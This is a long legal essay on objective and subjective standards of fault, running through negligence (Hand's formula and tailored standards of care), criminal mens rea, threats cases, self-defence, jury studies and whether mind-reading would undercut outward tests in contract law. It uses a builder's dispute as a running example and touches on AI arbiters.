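A builder must take reasonable care, but that does not settle how much care is reasonable. Learned Hand, the judge who was unmoved by twenty bishops, offered a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose and sank in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. A precaution is required when its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

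**B < P × L**

Suppose that builders who rebuild a wall like Ana's without looking for pipes crack one 10% of the time, and that the repair costs $2,000. Renting a pipe detector for $60 cuts the chance to 1%, which lowers the expected loss by $180, from $200 to $20. Ben was therefore negligent if he did not use one. Once he has used it, digging the last half-metre by hand might cost another $150 in labour. He need not do that, because it would prevent only the remaining $20 of expected loss.

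The probability has to be the one that a reasonable builder would have estimated before starting work, so it is not 100% just because the pipe cracked. But if the neighbour had told Ben that a pipe ran directly under the wall, the chance might have been 50% and the expected loss $1,000. Even a $400 survey would then have been worth paying for, unless he had a cheaper way to find the pipe. Ben's knowledge matters in the same way as the driver's knowledge of his failing brakes.

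Courts rarely have figures this neat, and an arbiter who invents them can make a guess look like a measurement. Some theorists also object to considering the cost of precautions at all. Ernest Weinrib, a Canadian legal philosopher, argues that the injurer's expense should not determine how much safety the victim may expect. Ben-Shahar and Porat reply that if a precaution suddenly became ten times cheaper, victims would surely be entitled to more of it, so cost must have mattered all along. In Steel's starker example, nobody has a duty to sacrifice an arm to save a stranger's two arms, and it is hard to explain why without mentioning what the arm's owner would lose.

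### A standard for each person

Ben-Shahar and Porat want to go much further than the existing exceptions. They would replace the reasonable person with a "reasonable you", a standard of care that a court sets for each defendant using data about them.

They start from the aim behind Hand's formula, which is to minimize the burden of precautions plus the expected harm. They then assume that people differ in skill and riskiness. A skilled person can take the same precaution more easily, while a risky person, such as a driver with poor eyesight, is more likely to cause harm at the same level of care. They conclude that the best level of care differs from person to person.

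Their example is an accident that would cost the victim $100. For an average person, low care costs $6 and leaves a 22% chance of the accident, medium care costs $16 and leaves 10%, and high care costs $26 and leaves 2%. Skilled people pay half the average for each level and unskilled people pay half as much again. Safe people create half the average risk and risky people create half as much again. Adding the cost of care to the expected harm gives these totals:

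| Person | Low care | Medium care | High care | Cheapest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $28 | $26 | $28 | Medium |
| Skilled | $25 | $18 | $15 | High |
| Unskilled | $31 | $34 | $41 | Low |
| Safe | $17 | $21 | $27 | Low |
| Risky | $39 | $31 | $29 | High |

If everyone takes medium care, the average total is $26. Tailored standards reduce it to $23 when there are equal numbers of skilled and unskilled people. They save the same amount when there are equal numbers of safe and risky people.

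The other premises are that courts can get reliable data and that people can foresee their own standard, since otherwise it could not change how they behave. Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that drivers know their own eyesight and reflexes better than they know the average driver's. That is plausible for eyesight but less so for judgment, and they admit that people may be too optimistic about their abilities. They suggest using data from driving records, medical tests, brain scans and online behaviour. They cite a 2013 finding that people who "liked" curly fries on Facebook tended to be more intelligent, though they accept that many such studies are preliminary. A court could infer very little about how fast a particular driver brakes from a correlation of that kind, even a solid one.

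They call their standard "subjective", but it compares a driver with a careful driver who has the same eyesight and reflexes, regardless of what the first driver meant to do or sincerely thought was safe. This standard would not have given Menlove the test he wanted. If he was unusually bad at stacking hay, he created more risk than other farmers, and a tailored standard might have required him to take the rick down sooner.

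Ben's inexperience could either excuse him from using the pipe detector or require him to use it. If he needs a whole day to work the detector, its cost rises to $250. Since it prevents only $180 of expected loss, his lack of skill would excuse him from using it. But if he also digs clumsily, his chance of cracking the pipe might be 20% without the detector and 2% with it. The detector would then prevent $360 of expected loss, so he would have to use it.

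### Incentives, equality and cost

Tailoring to skill discourages people from learning. In the example, an unskilled person spends $9 on low care. Someone who trains has to take high care and spends $13, so training leaves that person worse off even though it cuts the total cost to society by $16. Under a single standard, the same training reduces the cost of medium care from $24 to $8, and the person who trained keeps the whole saving. Tailoring to risk, by contrast, over-rewards people for becoming safer, because they gain $20 while society gains only $12. Under a single standard they gain nothing by becoming safer, since medium care costs everybody $16.

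Lower standards also encourage clumsy people to do more of what they are clumsy at, because their victims bear more of the harm. Ben-Shahar and Porat therefore suggest a version in which tailoring can raise a person's standard but never lower it. On their figures, training would then save an unskilled person $11 by cutting their costs from $24 to $13. This restores much of the incentive to learn, but not all of it, because society would gain $19 from the training.

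The simplest equality objection to tailoring is that two drivers could do exactly the same thing and only one would have to pay. Steel, however, thinks equality is one of the better arguments for tailoring, because the present rule demands the same conduct from everyone at very different personal cost. Medium care costs the skilled person $8 and the unskilled person $24. Tailoring to skill would bring these costs closer, to $13 and $9. But tailoring to risk would push costs apart, from $16 each to $6 for the safe person and $26 for the risky one, who may have been born with bad eyes. Victims also have a claim to equal treatment. In the skill example, a pedestrian who now faces a 10% risk from every driver would face 2% from some and 22% from others, without being able to tell which drivers were which.

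Australian judges have shown how difficult tailoring is in practice. Before *Imbree*, they had to ask what an inexperienced driver of ordinary prudence would have done, which meant separating the effects of inexperience from the driver's other failings. According to the High Court of Australia, four judges applied that test to the same accident, in which the damages were more than nine million Australian dollars, and reached four different results.

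Ben-Shahar and Porat would reduce the work by using only three grades of care. They would also presume that every defendant is highly skilled, which would give almost all defendants a reason to produce evidence that they are not. That shifts work onto defendants, who would have to reveal medical or psychological records to avoid an unfair standard, and data-protection law may limit what a court or a platform can do with those records. In *Safety Score Liability*, Ben-Shahar goes further and considers making people liable in proportion to how unsafely they habitually behave, a rule under which an arbiter would hardly need to examine the accident.

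The version that only raises standards for unusually skilled or risky people seems the most defensible, and it is close to what courts already do for specialists. An AI arbiter limited to the submitted record could rarely go further, because the parties are unlikely to file data on each other's reflexes.

### Whose idea of reasonable?

Under every version of the standard, somebody must decide what a careful person would have foreseen and how much effort to avoid harm is too much to expect. Mayo Moran, a Canadian legal scholar, argued in *Rethinking the Reasonable Person* (2003) that judges fill these gaps with their own sense of what is normal, so the reasonable person often resembles the judge. Judges who remember being boys may see throwing sharp objects as natural for a twelve-year-old, as in *McHale v Watson*. Judges have shown much less sympathy to adults with intellectual disabilities,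 who may be no better able than a twelve-year-old to avoid causing harm but whose failings seem strange to them.

Holmes's partial answer was that jurors are supposed to set aside their own peculiarities and speak for the community, and that specific rules leave less to anyone's taste. He admitted that different juries would still sometimes decide differently. Lord Macmillan conceded more in *Glasgow Corporation v Muir* (1943), the source of the phrase about eliminating the personal equation. He said that a subjective element remains, because what seems far-fetched to one judge may seem natural and probable to another.

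Moran wanted to keep objective standards, but to have judges ask whether the defendant had been indifferent to other people's interests instead of comparing the defendant's conduct with ordinary behaviour. Her test would excuse people who cannot do better, but would still hold a Menlove liable if he knowingly risked his neighbour's cottages. Holmes's point about the neighbours applies here too, because a victim's injuries are just as bad when the person who caused them cared a great deal.

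Replacing the judge with a language model would not remove the problem. Jurors change from case to case, but a single model used in thousands of disputes would apply the same idea of normal conduct to all of them. Researchers have begun to compare models' judgments of reasonableness with those of ordinary people. A partial remedy is to make the arbiter name the precaution the defendant should have taken. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an American casebook, tells students to begin the same way. If the arbiter finds only that Ben fell below the standard of a reasonable builder, the finding is difficult to challenge. But if the arbiter specifies that he should have spent $60 on a pipe detector, Ben can argue that no builder in the area uses one, and the neighbour can rebut this by producing three who do.

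## Criminal law: when guilt depends on the mind

Having to pay for the cracked pipe need not make anyone think much worse of Ben, but a fraud conviction would brand him a cheat. To convict him, a prosecutor would have to prove something about what he knew. Criminal courts consider people's states of mind more often than courts deciding contract or negligence claims, and criminal lawyers have more exact terms for them. The general term is mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", which means the state of mind that a crime requires.

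### One act, four states of mind

Older English and American criminal laws used words such as "malice" and "wilfully", whose meaning shifted from crime to crime. In 1962 the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* offered four defined terms instead. Like the Institute's Restatement of contract law, the Code is not binding by itself. However, *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) reports that thirty-four American states had adopted it or borrowed heavily from it.

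Suppose Mara, a roofer, drops a sack of broken tiles into a yard and it breaks a man's leg. Which crime she committed, if any, depends on what was in her mind when she let go.

| State of mind | What it means for a harmful result | Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious aim | She sees a man she hates and drops the sack to hit him |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that the act will cause it | She only wants to clear the roof, but the yard is packed and she is practically certain that the sack will hit somebody |
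| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | She knows that people often cross the yard, and does not look |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk but was not | It never occurs to her that anyone might be below, though the yard is the only way into the building |

If Mara had checked the yard and locked the gate, and a trespasser had then climbed over the wall, she would have had none of these states of mind. If the man had died, the Code would treat the death as murder if she acted with purpose or knowledge, usually as manslaughter if she was reckless, and as the lesser crime of negligent homicide if she was negligent.

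Purpose and knowledge differ in what the person wants. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives the example of a children's rights activist who blows up a factory that uses child labour. She would rather not hurt the night guard but is practically certain that the explosion will kill him, so she kills him knowingly, though not on purpose.

The lower two mental states are partly or wholly objective. A reckless person must be aware of the risk, and ignoring it must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A negligent person need not be aware of the risk, but the departure must still be gross, so a builder who makes an ordinary mistake may have to pay for a pipe but is not guilty of a crime.

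Under the Code, a court considers the defendant's state of mind separately for each part of a crime. The man in the first section who took a stranger's suitcase meant to take it, but he did not know that it belonged to somebody else. If a statute does not specify a state of mind, the prosecution has to prove at least recklessness. A person knows a fact under the Code if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless he actually believes that it is not. A courier who strongly suspects that his locked case contains drugs therefore cannot avoid a finding of knowledge by refusing to look inside.

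### Why punishment usually requires a guilty mind

The difference between punishing and compensating is very old. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) quotes a rule from the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi about a man who wounds another in a quarrel. He must swear that he did not do it "wittingly", which clears him of deliberate wrongdoing, but he must still pay the physicians.

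Punishment seems to require blame, as Steel argued, because it condemns a person. In an essay excerpted in Open Casebook's *Why Punish?*, the American legal scholar Henry Hart argued that only the community's condemnation distinguishes a criminal penalty from a civil one. Hardship alone doesn't make something a criminal penalty, since a person can lose more money on the stock market than in a courtroom, and a prisoner of war may live in worse conditions than a convict. If a court that convicts someone is telling the public that he deserves blame, it is telling them something false when he doesn't deserve it.

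Legislatures accept some exceptions, which lawyers call strict liability. A court will fine a driver for speeding even if she didn't know she was over the limit. The Model Penal Code would confine such rules to "violations", minor offences that cannot lead to prison, but legislatures have gone much further. In *Regina v G* (2008), a 15-year-old boy had pleaded guilty to a serious sexual offence against a child under 13. He had believed she was 15, but the statute made that belief no defence, and the House of Lords upheld his conviction.

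Criminal negligence is the other main exception. In 1994 the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, upheld the manslaughter conviction of an anaesthetist named Adomako, who had failed for several minutes to notice that his patient's oxygen tube had come loose. The usual justification for punishing negligence is that the person could have paid attention and had every reason to. That reasoning applies to a trained anaesthetist watching one patient, but not to someone who could not have seen the danger however hard she tried.

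### From a dead constable to a burning bin

English judges have twice moved serious crimes towards the objective standard, and both times the law moved back. On 2 March 1960 a police constable, Leslie Meehan, told a driver named Jim Smith to pull over. Smith, who was carrying stolen goods, accelerated. Meehan clung to the side of the car until its swerving threw him in front of oncoming traffic, which killed him.

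The House of Lords' *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1960) records that nobody suggested Smith meant to kill the man he killed. The prosecution argued that he had intended serious injury, which is enough for murder in England. The trial judge told the jury to convict if Smith "must as a reasonable man have contemplated" that serious injury was likely. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to death. According to LawTeacher's *DPP v Smith*, the Court of Criminal Appeal thought the test should have been subjective and substituted a manslaughter conviction, but the House of Lords restored the murder conviction. The Lords held that Smith's actual intention did not matter, provided that he was sane and capable of forming one.

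Holmes had taken much the same view of murder in 1881. Applied to Smith, it meant that a man could hang for failing to foresee what a more sensible man would have foreseen. Parliament reversed the rule with section 8 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*. A court or jury need not infer that a defendant intended or foresaw a result merely because it was the natural and probable consequence of his actions. It must decide from all the evidence whether he did. The obviousness of a result can still be evidence that the defendant foresaw it, but can no longer substitute for foresight.

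The second swing concerned recklessness. A man named Caldwell set fire to a hotel while drunk, and said he had been too drunk to think of the guests inside. Seneviratne, in *Carry on Caldwell*, explains the test the House of Lords laid down in Caldwell's case in 1981. A person was reckless about damaging property if his act created an obvious and serious risk of damage and he either recognised the risk and went ahead, or gave it no thought. Lord Diplock considered these two states of mind about equally blameworthy, which is plausible when the defendant was drunk. But the risk had to be obvious only to an ordinary prudent person, not to the defendant.

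Two years later, *Elliott v C* concerned a 14-year-old girl of below-average intelligence who had poured white spirit on the floor of a shed and lit it, destroying the shed. The magistrates acquitted her because they found that she would not have recognised the danger even if she had thought about it. The higher court was bound by *Caldwell* and reluctantly allowed the prosecutor's appeal. The *Caldwell* test also had an odd gap, because a person who considered the risk and wrongly concluded that there was none might not be reckless at all.

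The case that ended the rule involved two boys, aged 11 and 12, who were camping out. In the early hours they set fire to some newspapers in the yard behind a shop, threw them under a large plastic bin and left. They expected the paper to burn out on the concrete, but the fire spread to the shop and the buildings next to it and did about £1 million of damage. Although everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had realised the fire might spread, the judge had to tell the jury to make no allowance for their age. The jury convicted both, and the court put them under supervision for a year.

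In October 2003 the House of Lords quashed the convictions in *R v G* and abandoned the *Caldwell* test. The Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution* (2003) summarised their reasons. Someone who genuinely does not perceive a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but should not be convicted of a serious crime for that. It was "neither moral nor just" to convict people, above all children, because of what somebody else would have foreseen. A person is now reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances he knows of, to take that risk.

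The second half of that test is still objective, so a defendant cannot avoid guilt by sincerely thinking that the risk was worth taking. The judges also made an exception for people who miss a risk because they chose to get drunk, so Caldwell would probably have lost under the new rule.

Courts could also have spared the boys by comparing them with careful children of the same age, as the High Court of Australia had done with the boy in *McHale v Watson*. But that would have helped the girl in *Elliott* only if the courts had also allowed for her intelligence, and the House of Lords did not want to add one exception after another.

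### Threats on Facebook

American courts had to choose between the standards in cases about words, where criminal law is most like contract law. After his wife left him in 2010, Anthony Elonis posted violent lyrics on Facebook about killing her, shooting children at a school and attacking an FBI agent. He sometimes added that the posts were fiction or free speech. The trial judge told the jury to convict if a reasonable person would have foreseen that readers would take the posts as threats, and Elonis got 44 months in prison.

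In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the convictions. The federal statute on threats did not specify what state of mind the speaker must have, but the majority would not let a conviction rest only on how the posts looked to a reasonable reader. Proof that Elonis meant the posts as threats, or knew that others would see them that way, would be enough. The majority did not decide whether recklessness would also be enough. An appeals court upheld his convictions the next year because it was satisfied that a properly instructed jury would have convicted him anyway.

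In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court set the minimum mental state required to convict someone for making threats. Over about two years, Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a singer he had never met. She blocked him repeatedly, but he kept opening new accounts. Some messages implied that he was watching her, and one told her to die. Whalen stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. The Colorado courts had judged the messages by how a reasonable person would see them. The Supreme Court held that the constitutional protection of free speech requires the prosecution to prove at least recklessness, meaning that Counterman was aware others could regard his messages as threatening violence and sent them anyway.

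Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion still defines a threat by what it conveys to the person who receives it. It adds a requirement about the speaker's state of mind so that people who fear being misread do not stop saying lawful things. Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, partly because a threat does the same harm whatever its author was thinking. Holmes had made the same point about awkward neighbours. The majority's compromise is sensible for prison sentences, but its reasoning does not require a platform to know a user's state of mind before it lets someone block him.

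### Self-defence

People who use force in self-defence are often wrong about the danger. American courts usually require the belief in danger to be both sincere and reasonable, but they disagree about how far the hypothetical reasonable person should share the defendant's traits and experiences.

On 22 December 1984 Bernhard Goetz shot four young men on a New York subway train after one of them asked him for five dollars. None had shown a weapon. Muggers had injured Goetz three years earlier. The lower courts threw out the main charges, ruling that the prosecutor should have asked the grand jury only whether Goetz's beliefs were reasonable to him. In *People v. Goetz* (1986) New York's highest court restored the charges, reasoning that a purely personal test would let each citizen decide when shooting people was permissible. But it allowed the jury to consider his past experiences and what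 he knew about people like those he faced. A jury acquitted him of everything except carrying an illegal gun.

*State v. Leidholm* (1983) went further towards the defendant's own viewpoint. Janice Leidholm had stabbed her husband to death while he slept, after years of violence in the marriage. The trial judge told the jury to ask what a reasonably cautious person would have believed. North Dakota's Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that the jurors should have asked whether a person with her physical and mental characteristics, who saw what she saw and knew what she knew, would have thought the force necessary. This standard resembles the tailored one that Ben-Shahar and Porat proposed for negligence. A defendant whose fear was sincere but unreasonable can still lose under it.

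Under English law, a defendant who used force against a danger he honestly believed in has a defence if the force would have been reasonable had the danger been what he thought. An honest mistake can therefore be a complete defence to murder, even if it was foolish. Whether the belief was reasonable matters only as evidence of whether he really held it.

### How courts prove intent

In real trials, as Shen and colleagues point out, witnesses never testify that a defendant was "consciously aware of a substantial risk". Jurors infer the defendant's state of mind mostly from the act and its circumstances. Someone who buys petrol, waits until a house is empty and wears gloves probably started the fire on purpose. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held, much as Parliament had legislated, that a judge may not tell jurors to presume that people intend the ordinary consequences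 of their acts, though jurors may draw that conclusion if the evidence supports it.

Evidence of guilt is weaker when innocent people would be likely to act the same way. The woman in the first section hurried to cash a forged cheque. If an arbiter first thinks it 50% likely that she knew it was forged, and people who know are four times as likely to hurry as people who do not, her haste raises the estimate to 80%. If the bank was about to close for a holiday, honest customers would have hurried too, so her haste should hardly change the estimate.

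In English law, foreseeing a result is only evidence of intending it. In *R v Moloney* (1985), a soldier had killed his stepfather in a drunken contest over who could load and fire a shotgun faster. He said he had not aimed the gun and had no thought of hurting him. The House of Lords replaced his murder conviction with manslaughter. In *R v Woollin* (1998), it allowed a jury to find intention where death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant knew it.

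A confession is not conclusive either. Goetz told the police that he had intended "to murder them, to hurt them", and that he would have kept shooting if he'd had more bullets. The jurors heard a recording of the confession and acquitted him of attempted murder. They may have thought he was describing his anger afterwards more than his purpose on the train.

*Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain*, by Jones, Montague and Yaffe, describes an experiment in which an algorithm found differences between brain scans of people in knowing and reckless states of mind. The volunteers were scanned while they made their choices, but no court has a scan of the defendant at the moment of the crime.

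### Can ordinary people tell the four states apart?

Even with perfect evidence of a defendant's state of mind, jurors would still have to classify it correctly. To test whether they can, Shen and colleagues wrote thirty short stories in which a man named John causes harm, for example by leaving planks on a trail where two cyclists crash. Each story had five versions, one for each of the four culpable states of mind and one in which John was blameless, and only the middle sentence changed. Nine professors of criminal law matched the 150 versions to the intended categories 84% of the time.

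The study had 1,326 participants, 201 of whom did the main sorting task with the definitions in front of them. Each person read thirty stories and never saw two versions of the same one. In earlier experiments, the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley had shown people all the versions together, which made the differences hard to miss. Guessing would have been correct about 20% of the time.

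Ginther and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, then ran three more experiments with 1,613 new people. In the first, they simplified the definitions, for example by removing "consciously disregards" from the definition of recklessness. Separate groups rated how much punishment John deserved, on a scale from 0 to 9.

| John's state of mind | Correct in 2011 | Correct with the 2014 definitions | Average punishment in 2014 |
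|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 78% | 81% | 5.7 |
| Knowledge | 50% | 53% | 4.9 |
| Recklessness | 40% | 47% | 4.8 |
| Negligence | 48% | 63% | 3.4 |
| Blameless | 88% | 78% | 1.4 |

People recognised purpose and innocence well, but recognised the mental states in between poorly. In the 2011 study, they labelled reckless stories "knowing" 42% of the time, slightly more often than they labelled them correctly. In a homicide case, that error could lead to a conviction for murder instead of manslaughter. Simpler definitions helped people recognise negligence but made them worse at recognising blamelessness, though the two studies also recruited their volunteers differently.

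The wording of the stories mattered more. When John realised that harm was "very likely", 42% of people correctly called him reckless. When he realised only that there was "some risk", 70% did. Part of that gain must come from the question being easier, because seeing some risk is further from practical certainty than thinking harm very likely. Even when people sorted the cases better, they still punished knowledge and recklessness about equally. Many people apparently see the difference but do not think it matters much morally.

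These results concern harmful consequences, whereas a builder's knowledge of what his customer ordered is knowledge of an existing fact. The follow-up *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018) studied this kind of knowledge, such as knowing what is in a briefcase. In that study, ordinary people applied the four categories largely as the Code assumes, but they would often punish recklessness where the law requires knowledge.

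The stories in all these experiments included what John was thinking, which jurors in a trial have to work out. A juror who can sort such stories perfectly may therefore still misjudge a real defendant. Another finding suggests that bad outcomes also distort judgments of intent. Ginther and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which people judged an employer who sent a worker to do a dangerous repair. Even when the employer thought the chance of injury was only 3%, 35% of people in one condition said he had injured the worker intentionally.

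### Was Ben a fraudster?

If Ben committed fraud, he did so by billing Ana $9,000, not by rebuilding the wall, because the bill implied that she had ordered the work. A prosecutor would have to show that this was false, that Ben knew it was false, and that he meant to get money he was not entitled to. English law also requires dishonesty, which courts assess in two stages, one subjective and one objective. For the knowledge requirement, it is enough in England that Ben knew his claim *might* be untrue, so he could be guilty if he suspected that Ana wanted plaster and chose not to ask. A statute that requires full knowledge would protect him unless he was aware of a high probability that his claim was false and did not actually believe it was true.

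An honest mistake is a defence to any crime that requires knowledge, even if no sensible builder would have made it. Under the Model Penal Code, a mistake of law can also be a defence. If Ben knew that Ana expected plaster, but sincerely thought that "whatever the back wall needs" left the decision to him, he did not knowingly send a false bill. A contract court might still hold him to $900.

The model's 70% is therefore the probability that Ben knew she meant plastering, not the probability of fraud. Suppose that, if he knew this, there is an 80% chance he also knew her text did not authorise anything more, and that, if he knew both, there is a 90% chance he was after money he knew he was not owed. The probability of all three is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%.

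A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges mostly refuse to put a number on it, but the English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds ten elevenths, or about 91%. In a civil claim for fraud, English courts ask only whether it is more likely than not, while many American states require "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a higher standard. At a probability of 50%, Ana would fail under all of these standards.

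Further evidence could quickly change that. A message from Ben to his brother saying that Ana wanted plaster but would never check the bill would be evidence on all three points. If Ben had instead sent Ana photographs of the half-demolished wall and asked what colour of brick she liked, fraud would be hard to believe, since someone committing fraud would not usually give her the chance to stop him. His inexperience also makes an honest mistake more likely than it would be for a builder with twenty years' experience.

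An arbiter who only has to set the price may never need to answer these questions. If the contract claim depends on how a reasonable builder would have read Ana's text, the arbiter can decide it without calling Ben dishonest.

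## Arguments for judging from the outside, and which survive if minds can be read

Lawyers have given six main reasons for judging conduct by how it looks instead of by what the person was thinking. Some of these reasons assume that nobody can see another person's thoughts, so they would lose force if machines became good at working them out.

Each argument joins a claim about facts to a principle, and concludes that the arbiter should use an objective standard.

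| Argument | Claim about facts | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Nobody can reliably find out what someone else was thinking | An arbiter should not decide cases on facts it cannot establish |
| Reliance | People have to act on what others appear to mean | Whoever gives a false impression should bear the loss, not the person who reasonably believed it |
| Public meaning | Words get their meaning from shared use, not from the speaker's wishes | People owe what their words promised |
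| Notice | People cannot consult someone else's private thoughts before they act | People should be able to learn their rights and duties in advance |
| Equality | An outward test gives the same answer whenever people behave the same way | The law should treat like conduct alike |
| Cost | Outward facts are cheaper to prove | Settling a dispute should not cost more than it is worth |

Lawyers also use "objective" to mean several different things. Cohen's *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault* distinguishes four meanings in contract law: relying on evidence other than the parties' own testimony, holding people to what they outwardly expressed to each other, preferring a written document, and measuring people against an average. Better knowledge of minds would make only the first plainly unnecessary.

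### An arbiter that is never wrong

Suppose an arbiter has a machine that shows, without error, what anyone intended, knew or believed at any past moment. It is free to use. The arbiter uses it only after a dispute has begun, and the parties had no such machine when they dealt with each other. It would leave people with very little privacy, but that is a separate objection.

The argument from proof fails because the machine supplies the missing facts. Part of that argument is a worry about fraud, which Barnett (1986) explains in *A Consent Theory of Contract*. Suppose a farmer agrees to sell wheat in three months at $100 a tonne, and keeps a private note saying she never meant to be bound. If the price rises to $130, she produces the note and sells to somebody else. If it falls to $70, she hides the note and collects her $100. The note gives her a free option at the buyer's expense, but the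 machine would expose it as a fake.

The machine would not help against a farmer who really did intend, when she signed, to back out if the price rose. It would confirm that she was telling the truth about her intention, and if the law followed that intention, she would have the same free option without lying. David Hume raised this problem in 1751, in a passage that Barnett quotes. If a secret intention could undo a contract, Hume asked, "where is our security?" Barnett adds that this is a problem for people who think contracts bind because the parties willed them, since to be consistent they should follow the real intention whenever somebody can prove it.

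The farmer's buyer can still appeal to reliance, and so can someone who deals with a person who makes an honest mistake. Say Ruth emails Imran in March, offering her van for $8,000 when she meant to type $9,000. The price doesn't look odd, so Imran accepts and sells his old van. In June the machine confirms that Ruth meant $9,000 and that Imran had no idea. Imran still couldn't have seen the mistake in March, so it would be unfair to leave him without a van because of it.

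However, contract law gives Imran more than his reliance on Ruth's word can justify. If Ruth corrects herself a minute after he accepts, before he has done anything, he has lost nothing by believing her. Yet he can still hold her to the price, and if the van is worth $9,000 and she refuses to deliver it, he can claim the $1,000 he would have gained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021) contrasts this usual measure, which gives people what they expected to gain, with one that only repays what they lost by relying on the promise. If Imran had spent $150 on a roof rack that fits no other van, the second measure would give him $150.

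The two sums can be equal. Lon Fuller and William Perdue pointed out in 1936 that a buyer who relies on one deal and passes up an equally good offer elsewhere loses the whole bargain. The machine could show that Imran stopped looking for vans, but not what he would have found by continuing to look, because that is not a fact about anyone's mind. An arbiter might therefore keep the simple rule and give him the $1,000.

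Some binding contracts involve hardly any reliance. The American scholar Samuel Williston, whose views Shepley summarises in *Mutual Assent in Simple Contracts*, used the example of an offer made by post. A seller posts an offer, changes his mind and posts a withdrawal, but the buyer posts an acceptance before the withdrawal arrives. Courts hold that they have a contract. A mind-reading machine would show that the seller no longer wanted to sell when the buyer accepted, and the buyer may have done nothing in reliance on the offer except post a letter.

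Barnett makes a deeper objection, that the argument from reliance is circular, because whether it is sensible to act on a promise depends partly on whether the law will enforce it. If everyone knew that arbiters followed private intentions, a prudent Imran would double-check the price before selling his old van. So we cannot use reliance alone to decide which promises the law should enforce.

Barnett prefers to base the argument on notice. He holds that rights mark boundaries between people, and that the people affected need to know where those boundaries are before they quarrel. To become the owner of unclaimed land, a person has to do something others can see, such as staking it out, and not just privately believe the land is theirs. Similarly, people who give up a right by contract have to show the other side that they are doing so.

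Private intentions can also conflict, and knowing both perfectly does not settle which should prevail. If Ana meant plastering and Ben sincerely thought she meant rebuilding, the machine reports both, and the arbiter still has to decide who pays. Perillo (2000), in *The Origins of the Objective Theory of Contract Formation and Interpretation*, retells an example from the eighteenth-century moral philosopher William Paley. The conqueror Tamerlane promised a besieged garrison that no blood would be shed if they surrendered. They surrendered, and he buried them alive. The machine would confirm that he had meant his words literally, so he kept his promise if a speaker's intention determines what was promised. Paley held Tamerlane to what he knew the garrison had understood him to promise.

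The argument from notice therefore holds even if a machine can read minds, at least for contracts, where one person's rights would otherwise depend on another person's thoughts. It is much weaker when the only thoughts at issue are the actor's own. A driver knows whether a mechanic has warned him about his brakes, but he may have to guess what speed a court will consider reasonable. A rule about what he knew therefore gives him clearer notice than a rule about what a careful person would have done. This is partly why notice is a poor reason for applying objective tests to serious crimes.

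The arguments from notice and reliance would both lose most of their force if the parties had the machine too. If Imran's phone could have shown him what Ruth meant, he would have known about her mistake, and contract law already stops people from profiting from a mistake in the terms that they know about. Both arguments depend on what the parties could find out at the time, not on what the arbiter can find out later. Ordinary AI assistants could begin to expand what the parties can find out. If Imran could easily have asked one whether the price was likely a mistake, and it would have told him that it was, a court might one day decide that he had reason to know.

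The argument from equality holds up less well if minds can be read. Chief Justice Tindal objected to a standard that varied from person to person like the length of their feet, but this variation is no problem for a machine that can read each mind accurately. It could apply one rule consistently to everybody, such as "pay only if you knew of the danger". An outward test can also treat very different people alike, as it would if it punished both a thief and a man who picked up the wrong suitcase by mistake. The argument does survive as it applies to victims because, as Holmes pointed out, a clumsy neighbour hurts them just as badly as a careless one.

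Judging by intent is now cheaper. Using the machine to find out what Ben knew is free, whereas deciding what a reasonable builder would have understood may take two experts and a day's hearing. But the rule also affects how carefully people write. According to Perillo, Chief Justice Brook warned in the sixteenth century that following people's meaning instead of their words would make them careless. If Ruth knows she won't be held to her typing errors, she has less reason to check her emails, and the people who read them will have to deal with the confusion.

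### Judges who distrusted witnesses

The argument from proof has a long history in English law. In the fifteenth century Chief Justice Brian remarked that "the devil himself knoweth not the thought of man". Perillo takes the line from a treatise by the American scholar Arthur Corbin, who added that Brian was "perhaps" mistaken. In *Doctor and Student*, a legal dialogue of the early sixteenth century, the student explains that human law cannot judge a person's intention and has to leave it to God. If a father promises a man £20 to marry his daughter, and the man marries her, the father has to pay, even if he never thought he was binding himself.

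From the late 1500s, courts did not let the parties to a civil case testify on their own behalf, because anyone with money at stake had a motive to lie. So when nineteenth-century judges and textbook writers began to describe a contract as a "meeting of the minds", all the judges' evidence still came from documents, circumstances and witnesses who had nothing to gain. On Perillo's reading of the cases, the new language rarely changed the result when the question was whether a contract existed or what it meant. He disagrees with several historians who have concluded that contract law was subjective then and became objective later to suit businesses in a national market.

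The philosopher Jeremy Bentham attacked the ban, and legislatures gradually removed it, in England between 1843 and 1851 and in American states from the 1840s. At first some courts, including one in New Hampshire in 1864, thought it natural that parties who could now testify should be able to say what they had intended. Others soon disagreed. In the New York case *Dillon v. Anderson* (1870), a lawyer asked his own client, "Did you intend to make an individual contract?" The trial judge disallowed the question, and the appeal judges agreed. English judges decided *Smith v Hughes*, the case about the oats, the next year.

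Perillo concludes that lawyers made the parties' testimony about their own intentions irrelevant because they had lost the rule that barred parties from testifying. American courts had adopted the objective theory about a dozen years before Holmes published it in 1881, so he did not invent it.

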